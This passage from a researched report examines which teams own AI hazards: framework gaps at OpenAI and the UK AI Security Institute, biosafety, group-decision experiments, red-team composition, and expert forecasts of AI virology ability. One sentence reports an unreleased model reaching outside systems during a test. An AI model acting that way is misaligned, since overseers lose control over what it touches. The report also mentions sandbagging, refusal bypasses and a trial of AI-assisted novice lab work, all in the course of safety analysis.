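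Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. It would reach 75% on governance but only 47% on identification. A weak company could therefore improve a great deal on governance by copying others, but no company's commitments on searching for unknown risks are worth copying.

None of the twelve companies scored on governance had established a central function to coordinate all its risk management. NVIDIA came closest, with a score of 50%, by mentioning risk teams that have "the authority and expertise to intervene", though it did not specify their roles. Nine companies scored zero. Without such a function, a company can have no one responsible for noticing unlisted hazards, even if every listed hazard has a capable owner.

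Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended red teaming that it had described in 2022. They scored whether a commitment was present but could not judge its quality, so a company could earn marks for hiring outside auditors who lacked the expertise to find anything. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. An AI Lab Watch assessment gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave them almost equal scores. The precise ranking deserves little weight, but harsh marking does not easily explain a score near zero for all twelve companies.

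Some of the documents have changed since the researchers scored them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they had scored and removed its promise to pause unilaterally. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, however, OpenAI still judged its newest model by its April 2025 framework.

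### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. It also described a process for identifying "unknown unknowns", a kind of commitment that Stelling and colleagues later found almost nowhere.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. The company now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also created a second list, of "research categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but are not ready for tracking. That list includes sandbagging, as well as nuclear and radiological capabilities, but not persuasion.

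To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them;
- severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new: nobody could have done the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021;
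- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it from following.

OpenAI writes that persuasion does not fit these criteria and refers to its definition of severe harm, but it does not address the five criteria one by one. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling the origin of images and text. It is very unlikely that OpenAI excluded persuasion because it could not be measured, since OpenAI had been measuring it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium", the second of four levels. OpenAI says the two lower levels had played no part in its decisions, so a "medium" rating would not have delayed a product, which makes the timing less suspicious.

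The criteria also affect hazards that OpenAI never tracked. A lonely user's growing dependence on a chatbot is neither instantaneous nor, usually, irremediable. The first criterion is hard for a boundary hazard to meet, because nobody can show that a causal path exists until specialists from several fields have worked it out together. The criteria are a reasonable way to rank hazards a company already understands, but they are poorly suited to finding others.

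Fortune (2025) reported that several commentators praised version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for its clearer categories, while others objected to the removal of persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz counted the inclusion of persuasion among the first version's strengths, since similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He objected that version 2 did not even make it a research category. He also thinks it is hopeless to defend only against dangers that can be described in detail.

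In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assigned persuasion to three places outside the framework: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns. It also promised to keep studying how models affect users' emotional well-being. One part of persuasion stayed in the framework under the research category for long-range autonomy, which covers models that can carry out an attack unaided, including by tricking people where necessary.

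People at OpenAI still work on persuasion, but their work is no longer tied to release decisions. Under the framework, a model that reaches "High" in a tracked category must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. When OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the framework required stronger safeguards. A finding that a model was extraordinarily persuasive would not trigger that requirement.

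The law has since brought part of the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks it covers. The threshold for severe harm is far lower here, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, with examples of each, but no tiers for manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is still developing a way to do so for manipulation.

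OpenAI argues that monitoring a product in use works better against influence campaigns than testing a model beforehand. This is plausible, because a single persuasive message may look harmless until an investigator finds ten thousand like it. But OpenAI cannot monitor models whose weights it has published, such as gpt-oss, when other people run them on their own computers. Özcan and colleagues note that the European Code of Practice addresses this difficulty by encouraging developers of such models to concentrate on safeguards before release.

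OpenAI's new definition of manipulation is also narrower than the word suggests. It covers the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, all planned by people. If a chatbot flatters a vulnerable person for months, there may be no strategy behind it, and if a hundred people are harmed this way on different days, there may be no single incident.

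### Bias leaves the British institute's remit

When the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child abuse images.

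Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that he wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks, especially those with security implications, and thought the new name matched what the public expected of it. Bias would stay with his own department, which was supporting technical and social remedies through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and was also working on ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly (AI assurance).

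Ministers also denied that much had changed. In the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and the institute's chair said much the same. This does not match the remit published in 2023, which named bias first among its examples, though it may well describe what the staff did each day.

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said the narrower approach could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. He could not tell whether the government still had a plan for them. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, also objected, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*. Khlaaf (2025), writing for the AI Now Institute,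 feared that even within its narrower remit, the AI Security Institute would scrutinise military uses of AI only superficially in its work with the defence ministry, and then declare them safe.

Kyle's reply to Birtwistle's point is stronger than critics allowed, because he named both a department and a programme. But the programme, as he described it, supports remedies for bias, not the testing of new models before release. The institute has access to unreleased models, and nothing in Kyle's letter gives the department's fairness staff the same access, so the department may be responsible for a hazard it cannot examine.

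In February 2025 Kyle was in charge of both the institute and the work on bias, so he could have settled any doubt about which team should look at a particular problem. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists the institute under the Cabinet Office. If the bias work stayed where Kyle put it, no one below the top of government is in charge of both teams.

Bias can also be a security problem. The outbreak monitor described earlier learns from clinic notes, which are scarce for people who seldom see a doctor. If this makes the model slow to notice disease among migrant workers, a fairness researcher would call it biased, while a biosecurity specialist would worry that an epidemic could start there unnoticed. Someone reading the institute's remit literally might check the monitor only for weaknesses an attacker could use and leave this one to the other department, which does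 not look for epidemics.

However, the remit is only a rough guide to what the institute does. Its Human Influence team studies persuasion and emotional attachment, which are not among the minister's examples of serious risks. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its main framework two months after the institute changed its name, so the British government now has a dedicated team researching a hazard that the company addresses through an exploratory policy.

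### Accidents in biology

A hazard can lack an owner even when no one has removed it from a framework. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, which Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman published in August 2026, argues that most assessments of AI and biology have focused on deliberate misuse (biosecurity) and neglected accidents (biosafety).

Laboratory accidents have long caused harm in both legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. AI is making advanced biological work easier, so more people are attempting it. Some of them will work in what Sudarshan and Hersman call a "gray zone" of hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and new companies that mean no harm but have no biosafety staff and work at the edge of the usual rules or outside them.

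Total risk can rise even if AI makes each experiment safer. Suppose AI triples the number of experiments with dangerous organisms while its advice halves the chance of an accident in each. The expected number of accidents is then 3 × ½ = 1.5 times what it was. If most of the extra experiments take place in garages and rented rooms, the chance of an accident in each may well rise rather than fall.

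OpenAI's documents fit the GovAI argument quite closely. The *Preparedness Framework* associates its "High" biological threshold with an increase in terror attacks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers CBRN "attacks or accidents", but its tiers measure how much a model helps someone to develop weapons and other threats. A tester who followed them would learn whether a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, but would have no reason to check whether it reminds a well-meaning student to use a safety cabinet.

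A virologist could ask that question in an afternoon, so the expertise is not especially scarce. The obstacle is that the threat model starts with an attacker, so the virologist is given the wrong task.

Sudarshan and Hersman accept that laboratory accidents usually do less damage than deliberate attacks, though they happen more often, and that biosafety cannot replace measures aimed at the worst attacks. They point out that the same precaution often serves both purposes. Keeping track of dangerous samples makes theft harder and also prevents accidents, while reports of near misses can expose work that should not be going on at all. Their four priorities would spread responsibility beyond AI developers:

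- developers would require proof of biosafety standards before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities;
- a central registry would collect accidents and near misses that involve AI;
- insurers, investors and funders of research would check biosafety before they paid;
- laboratories run by robots would have to meet containment standards, with set conditions for stopping an experiment.

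Accidents in an established laboratory, such as one at a university, already have an owner, because the laboratory has its own safety rules and people to enforce them. This doesn't cover hobbyists, whose only source of advice may be the model. The proposal about access would help with the most capable models, but a hobbyist could still download a model with public weights.

### Whether narrow remits are a fault

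Organisations have good reasons to keep a remit narrow. OpenAI writes that it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. A team that covers three subjects can hire specialists in them and be held responsible for what it misses. If it covered thirty, the problem of many hands would return, because everyone would be slightly responsible for everything. The British institute tests hacking ability better than most organisations could, and it might not if it also had to settle disputes about freedom of speech.

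Critics who look only at a list of categories will also overcount the gaps. Persuasion is on neither list in the Preparedness Framework, but the same document explains how OpenAI will handle it elsewhere. A fairer test is to check whether a hazard has a hazard owner wherever it has been moved. The answers below are based only on published documents.

| Hazard | Who examines it | Who can act on it |
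|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks with OpenAI's models | A research leader for cybersecurity | OpenAI's leadership, on expert advice and with fixed thresholds; the board can overrule it |
| Manipulation with OpenAI's models | Investigators of misuse, mostly after release | The same leadership, without fixed thresholds |
| Bias in new models, in Britain | Possibly the department that runs the fairness programme | Unclear |
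| Accidents in an established laboratory | The laboratory's safety staff | The laboratory |
| Accidents in a hobbyist's garage | Nobody | Nobody, unless the developer controls access |
| A kind of risk that no framework lists | Whoever happens to notice it | Unclear |

Moving a hazard to another document is harmless if the people responsible for that document accept the hazard and are given the access and powers they need to handle it. An organisation that narrows its remit could name the new owner and publish that owner's agreement. Kyle's letter and OpenAI's announcement each named a new owner but did not include that owner's agreement.

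The reply works least well for boundary hazards, because a narrower remit creates another boundary where they can go without an owner. The issue of narrower remits arose at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and given biology and cybersecurity to separate senior staff. Constantin's article concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had strong leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

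The subjects have separate owners who, on OpenAI's account, share a manager one level up. By Faverge's reasoning about levels of management, this is about as good as a divided structure can be. A smokescreen attack on an outbreak monitor would fall between the biological leader and the cybersecurity leader. Jain could quickly assign it to either of them, but only after one of them had recognised half of the hazard as worth mentioning.

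## Experiments and workshops: whether mixed groups pool what their members know

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied whether people in groups mention what only they know. In their standard experiment, the hidden profile, researchers divide the facts among the members so that what most members know points to a wrong answer and only the combined facts point to the right one. These experiments come close to measuring the detection model's c, the chance that two specialists connect what they noticed.

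### Three specialists and eleven facts

Suppose a security tester, a biosecurity specialist and a clinician must decide whether a health agency should switch on the outbreak monitor. They know eleven facts between them, and each deserves the same weight.

| Who knows the facts | For switching on | For waiting |
|---|---|---|
| All three | It detected past outbreaks early; it is cheap; it runs on existing computers; doctors have asked for it | It sometimes raises false alarms |
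| Security tester only | None | Outsiders can add items to the news feed; nothing records who added them |
| Biosecurity specialist only | None | A false alarm could draw staff away from a real attack; the agency has no reserve staff |
| Clinician only | None | Staff ignore alarms after several false ones; nobody confirms an alarm before acting on it |

Each specialist knows the same four facts for switching it on and three for waiting. If they vote before sharing what they know, they will all vote to switch it on. Together they know four facts for switching it on and seven for waiting, so a full exchange would reverse the decision.

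Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used the same division of eleven facts to explain why a group is unlikely to share everything its members know. A fact that all three specialists know has three chances to come up. If each specialist mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, while a fact known to only one comes up with probability 0.3. On average, the group would then hear 2.6 facts for switching on (4 × 0.66) and 2.5 for waiting (0.66 + 6 × 0.3), so the two sides would sound about equal.

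People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. If the specialists mention favourable facts with probability 0.4 and unfavourable ones with probability 0.2, the group hears on average 3.1 facts for switching on and 1.7 for waiting. The discussion would make everyone more confident in the wrong decision.

### What happened in the experiments

Stasser and Titus tested whether groups pool what their members know, using 228 psychology students in groups of four. Each group chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. Some groups received all the facts. In the others, each member saw only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. The researchers arranged the rest of the facts so that members would either lean towards B or divide between B and C.

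| Facts each member received | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| A part that favoured B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| A part that favoured either B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, the best candidate, compared with seven (18%) of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided among members. Each of those seven included at least two members who preferred A from the start. Stasser and Titus had told everyone that other members might have different information, but this warning was evidently not enough to lead most of the groups with divided facts to A.

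The researchers collected the descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to work from memory. Specialists can bring notes and might do better for that reason alone.

Many later experiments found the same difficulty. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone knew everything, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two correlations from the same analysis:

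- 0.56 between the quality of the decision and coverage, meaning how much of the members' unique information the group brought up;
- 0.25 between the quality of the decision and focus, meaning how far the group concentrated its discussion on unique information.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so coverage accounts for about 31% of the variation in decision quality and focus for about 6%. A hazard team would therefore do better to hear every member's unique facts once than to discuss a few of them at length, though these are only correlations, and groups that share more may also be more careful in other ways.

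Hidden profiles differ from hazard searches in ways that could make the results either too pessimistic or too optimistic. They could be too pessimistic because the volunteers were not experts in the facts they held, and nothing marked one member as the person to ask about a subject. A virologist at a meeting of engineers knows that the others will expect comments on viruses. The results could be too optimistic because the students could recognize a good point about a candidate without help. In a hazard search, the fact that outsiders can add items to a news feed looks minor until somebody explains what an attacker would gain from it. The students also chose from a list of three candidates, whereas a hazard team doesn't get a complete list of hazards to choose from.

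### Sharing facts and using them

A group can hear all the facts and still decide badly. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) had individuals read the full exchange of information, and most of those whose own facts had been misleading still didn't find the right answer. They judged new information partly by whether it agreed with their first preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that this effect alone would cause almost half of all groups to fail, even if every member shared everything.

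Two recent experiments tested whether a language model that was not given the right answer could help as a facilitator. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five people had ten minutes in a text chat to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had a model that invited quiet members to speak and kept track of the arguments. Others had a human facilitator, a single reminder to share information, or no help.

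The model got more people to contribute. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the groups it helped, compared with 39% of the groups without help. On average, the groups it helped mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts. But 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without help, 30% of the groups with a human facilitator and 21% of the groups that saw the reminder. These differences could easily be due to chance.

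Most of the groups without help had heard enough to choose correctly. If they had counted the good and bad points mentioned in their own discussions, 60% would have picked the best city. Their choices depended more on what they heard about the city they had first favoured than on what they heard about the best one.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from 138 groups of three, each choosing a job candidate. A language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon, but only when it predicted that intervening would help. With the model, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

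Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast between the two experiments. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so once members had shared their facts, anyone could count the ratings. Alsobay's groups had to judge how much each fact mattered, as a hazard team does. In Alsobay's experiment, every member's facts also favoured the same wrong city, while in Córdova's, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, which gave people a reason to compare what they knew.

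Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the improvement may have come from persuading the last doubter rather than from finding the answer. Such persuasion would not necessarily help a hazard team, because a lone doubter may be right.

### Which remedies improved decisions

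Nicholson and colleagues sort earlier remedies by whether they improved the exchange of information, the decision, or both.

| Remedy | More or better exchange of information | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Making clear which member knows about what | Yes | Yes |
| Requiring the group to rank every option | Yes | Yes |
| Including a member who really disagrees | Yes | Yes |
| Assigning each member one option to argue for | Yes | No |
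| Training members to watch for missing information | Yes | No |
| Changing the size of the group | No | No |
| Making the group answer to an outside audience | No | No |

Changing the order of discussion had one of the largest effects. When groups exchanged facts before stating preferences, 40% solved the problem, compared with 7% of groups that stated preferences first. A convenor assessing hazards can likewise ask everyone what they have observed before asking anyone whether the system is safe.

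Real disagreement seems to help more than disagreement an organiser assigns. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested 135 groups of three and found that groups did better when their members began with different preferences than when they all preferred the same wrong candidate. Stasser and Titus had expected the same result, but their divided groups did no better than the others, so disagreement does not reliably help. In one experiment cited by Nicholson and colleagues, appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions but also caused more personal friction.

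Nicholson and colleagues tested a method that is closer to a hazard search. They asked groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong, explain why, and consider what could be done about it. The exercise improved information sharing and decisions in a hiring task. It also makes it easier for people to raise doubts, because the failure is assumed from the start and nobody has to accuse a colleague of causing it.

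Groups may also pool information better when some members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but when each member had unique clues, the best groups were those in which two or all three members knew each other. Specialists whom a company contracts for a single day have unique knowledge and have never met, which is the combination that did worse in this experiment. A company could invite the same people back or include in each group some of its own staff who already know one another.

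### Experiments on hazard lists

Finding a hazard is a different task from choosing a candidate. We found no experiment that gave the same AI system to individuals, single-field teams and mixed teams and then compared the hazards they listed, which would be the most relevant test. The closest evidence comes mainly from hospitals and addresses only parts of the question.

Nurses working alone tend to miss hazards that depend on two facts. In *Patient safety in the 'Room of Horrors' simulation*, 30 students, 30 novice nurses and 30 experienced nurses searched a mock hospital room with 11 planted hazards. Most noticed food beside a patient who was not allowed to eat. Many missed that a patient whose blood tests showed liver trouble was still receiving acetaminophen, a painkiller that can damage the liver. Both facts lie within nursing, so two people from different fields would probably find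 such a combination even harder to spot. The study did not test teams, so it does not show whether a second person would have helped.

Teams miss hazards too. Many hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each step of a process could go wrong and scores them for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* checked the lists that hospital groups had made for two antibiotics. Other health professionals thought of further failures, and the groups had also left out missed doses, the failures that staff most often reported to the hospital's incident database. A hazard team can make the same check with little effort by reading past incident reports, if the system has been in use long enough to have any.

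Having more people review a finished list may change it only slightly. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator at a British radiotherapy centre listed 34 possible failures in lung treatment. A meeting of people from several professions then removed two and added four, so 32 of the final 36 came from one person. The facilitator may have done a thorough job, or seeing the list may have led the meeting to focus on the failures already on it. To find out, the centre would have needed a second group that started without the list.

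The radiotherapy staff disagreed much more about scores than about the list. For half of the original 34 failures, at least one type of score varied by more than five points on a ten-point scale. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* likewise found that professions and institutions ranked the same failures differently. Such differences can arise because one profession knows something the others don't, or only because people use the scale differently.

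An engineering experiment compared single fields with mixed groups more directly. In *Disciplinary barriers need communication* (2025), people from different disciplines made design decisions for a cabin, first alone and then in groups of three. The group decisions were significantly better. However, everyone had already thought about the problem once before joining a group, and the task was to choose a design rather than to find what could go wrong.

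### Who sits on an AI red team

We also found no experiment that varied the professional fields on an AI red team while keeping everything else the same. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some required no expertise, and others recruited licensed professionals. The exercises also differed in instructions, targets and time limits, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of expertise. The paper's own experiment varied the instructions and kept expertise fixed.

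The closest controlled study of an AI product concerns personal background rather than profession. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 27 pairs of software engineering students to prioritise 24 proposed features for an AI system that would help a bank approve loans. Some features were unfair to certain groups. The 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ student rejected unfair features more consistently than the other 14. The researchers paired students at random but chose which characteristic to compare only after the task, when they saw that sexual orientation divided the pairs almost evenly. With so few pairs, other differences between the students could explain the result.

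People who have experienced a harm may also judge it differently. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. The participants used their experiences to provoke biased answers from language models, though the work also caused them stress. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not show that outsiders would have found less. They cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did, but recognising a harm when shown it is only part of finding it.

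Including an expert can even narrow a team's search for hazards. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of AI red teams, found that teams sometimes rely on a specialist's view in place of the users' own. A teacher, for example, may know what pupils should ask a homework chatbot but not what they actually ask. A team studying AI's effects on teenagers may therefore need both a psychologist and teenagers, or at least records of teenagers' conversations with chatbots.

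The missing experiment would be expensive but possible. Researchers could take a test system and plant several boundary hazards that developers had already found and fixed elsewhere. Specialists would first write private notes on what they noticed, then meet in single-field or mixed groups. For each hazard whose two halves both appeared in a group's private notes, the researchers could check whether the group put them together. The proportion of these hazards that groups put together would directly estimate c.

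The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. Córdova and colleagues needed 46 groups of three in each of three conditions, or 414 participants, to detect an improvement from about 33% to 57%. Few studies could recruit 414 virologists, security testers and clinicians. Graduate students in those fields would be easier to find, though they might notice less.

### The violet teaming workshop

Without such an experiment, the most detailed account of specialists searching for AI hazards together is Batalis and colleagues' November 2026 description of a workshop on disease monitoring. Their method, which they call violet teaming, combines red teaming with work on remedies and covers both the technology and how people and institutions would use it.

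The organisers divided the participants into groups of four or five and tried to put at least one person from each of four kinds of expertise in every group:

- the use of the technology, in this case monitoring for disease;
- the technology itself, including virology, genetics and AI for biological data;
- policy and the running of government programmes;
- security, including AI security and terrorism.

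Each group followed one imaginary AI tool through three sessions, each with about an hour for discussion. In the first, members played advisers to the US Department of Defense and chose a tool that would improve monitoring. They then played well-funded attackers and asked whether the same tool would help them cause harm. Finally, they played government managers who had to introduce the tool and deal with the weaknesses they had found. A moderator took notes, and each session ended with a short review.

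In the attackers' session, the groups concluded that these monitoring tools would be of little use for designing dangerous pathogens, which has been the focus of public debate about AI and biology. Including the tools in an attack made the plan slower and more complicated than the alternatives. The groups thought the smokescreen of false alarms was a more realistic danger.

One group also considered an intruder who makes the monitor display a false laboratory result. Better computer security would make this harder but could not rule it out. The group proposed that staff telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. This works even if nobody knows how the intruder got in, and it requires no change to the AI model. However, it adds a delay and requires someone at the laboratory to answer the call.

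In another case, policy experts pointed out that a promising proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group revised it. This is perhaps the clearest example of one field supplying a fact the others lacked. Batalis and colleagues do not record who contributed which part of the smokescreen, and a single security expert might have thought of it.

The organisers had no comparison group, so they cannot say whether a team from one field, or four specialists working separately, would have found the same hazards. They studied one topic and reported their own impressions of an event they had designed. The tools were imaginary, so nobody tried to corrupt a real data feed or measured how staff respond to repeated false alarms. The workshop shows that a mixed group can identify a boundary hazard and a practical remedy within a day, but not how often that happens.

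The order of the sessions could have both helped and hindered the search for dangers. Batalis and colleagues believe that people spoke more candidly about misuse because they knew they would later get to fix the problems. But the groups chose a tool and argued for its benefits before they looked for its dangers, and the hidden-profile experiments suggest that people discount facts that contradict an early preference. Playing the attacker may have counteracted this tendency. An organiser could test the effect of the order by having half of the groups begin with misuse.

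When participants from different fields lacked shared background knowledge, the discussion sometimes wandered or stayed abstract. In the misuse session, some groups also spent time debating what to focus on because the organisers had left parts of the scenario open. But these open discussions produced the most original ideas, which a more detailed scenario might have prevented even if it saved time.

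### Running a mixed session

A convenor should seat every relevant field in every group. If the biologists sit at one table and the security testers at another, only the moderators can connect their findings. Four fields make six pairs, so an hour-long discussion allows ten minutes for each pair. Making clear at the start what each person knows takes a few minutes and has improved decisions in experiments.

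Batalis and colleagues recommend an introductory session or fuller background material. Each specialist could write one page for the others that briefly explains their field and lists the facts about this system that worry them most. If everyone reads the pages, facts that only one person knew become shared, and the group moves closer to the position of the fully informed student groups, 83% of which chose well. Specialists will leave out facts whose importance they don't see, so the group still needs to meet.

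Participants can also work alone before they talk. *Tool for identifying occupational exposures and risks in agriculture (TIERRA)* (2026) describes a method for coffee farms in Uganda in which people rated each hazard individually, saw the average ratings, and then discussed the hazards in groups of five or six from mixed professions. An average can hide the rating of the one person who knows about a hazard. If a virologist rates a hazard 9 out of 10 and four colleagues rate it 2, the average is 3.4, which looks reassuring. The convenor should show the full range of ratings and ask the person who gave the highest to explain it. For an AI system, participants should also list hazards before they see anyone else's list, since the radiotherapy meeting changed so little of the list it received.

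Specialists may not have time for all of this. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026) followed a children's hospital service in which staff proposed 19 team risk assessments over six months. They completed eight, and seven of the others failed because participants lacked time. A convenor with only one free afternoon could examine a single use of a model, such as disease monitoring, rather than discuss the model's risks in general.

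Participants will also raise good questions at the wrong moment. During a session on misuse, a clinician might ask who would receive the alarms at night, which is unrelated to attackers but could matter more to patients. Batalis and colleagues found that reviews at the end of each session helped catch such questions, and they suggest that future organisers set up a separate way to record them. The record should list who will answer each question and by when, because the group will have disbanded by then.

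## Forecasts and ratings checked: how well specialists judge AI in their own fields

Pooling specialists' knowledge across fields is useful only if that knowledge is right. Usually nobody can check, because the harms under discussion have never happened. In a few cases, however, researchers asked specialists to forecast a figure and later learned the true one, or had several specialists rate the same chatbot answers and compared the ratings. The forecasts all concern biology and the ratings all concern mental health, so the results may not hold for specialists in hacking or interpretability.

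### A virology test that a model passed years early

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, created the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether AI models could give the kind of help a virologist seeks from colleagues when an experiment fails. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratories. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other virologists reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

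Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%. The forecasters then considered 13 capabilities that AI models might gain. Assuming a model matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

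Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a virology test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their expertise, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had attempted. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, could already beat the median virologist.

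The experts had laboratory knowledge. More than three quarters had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The generalists also expected a long wait, so forecasting skill did not help either.

One possible reason is that virologists know how hard such questions are for people, who learn the answers over years from colleagues and failed experiments. SecureBio suggests that models pieced the answers together from papers, online forums and patents. It also asked some of the virologists who took part in the test whether they used language models in their work. All of them said no, so they may have been less likely to notice how quickly the models were improving.

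The risk estimates are much harder to check than the date. The chance of going ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish the two estimates. The experts also may not have held their estimates very firmly. Once o3 had passed the test, their reasoning implied a risk of about 1.5%, but a second panel, surveyed later in 2025, again gave a median of 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the second panel had a different mix of people and answered a slightly broader question.

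The mistake about timing could still have delayed safeguards. The experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass refusals and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. A developer who trusted the 2030 date would have seen little urgency in protecting its models in 2025.

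### A trial with 153 novices

A model that can answer a virologist's questions may not be much help to a novice in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025 to test this. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave 76 of them ordinary internet access and the other 77 the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

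The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA correctly, and using cells to produce a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

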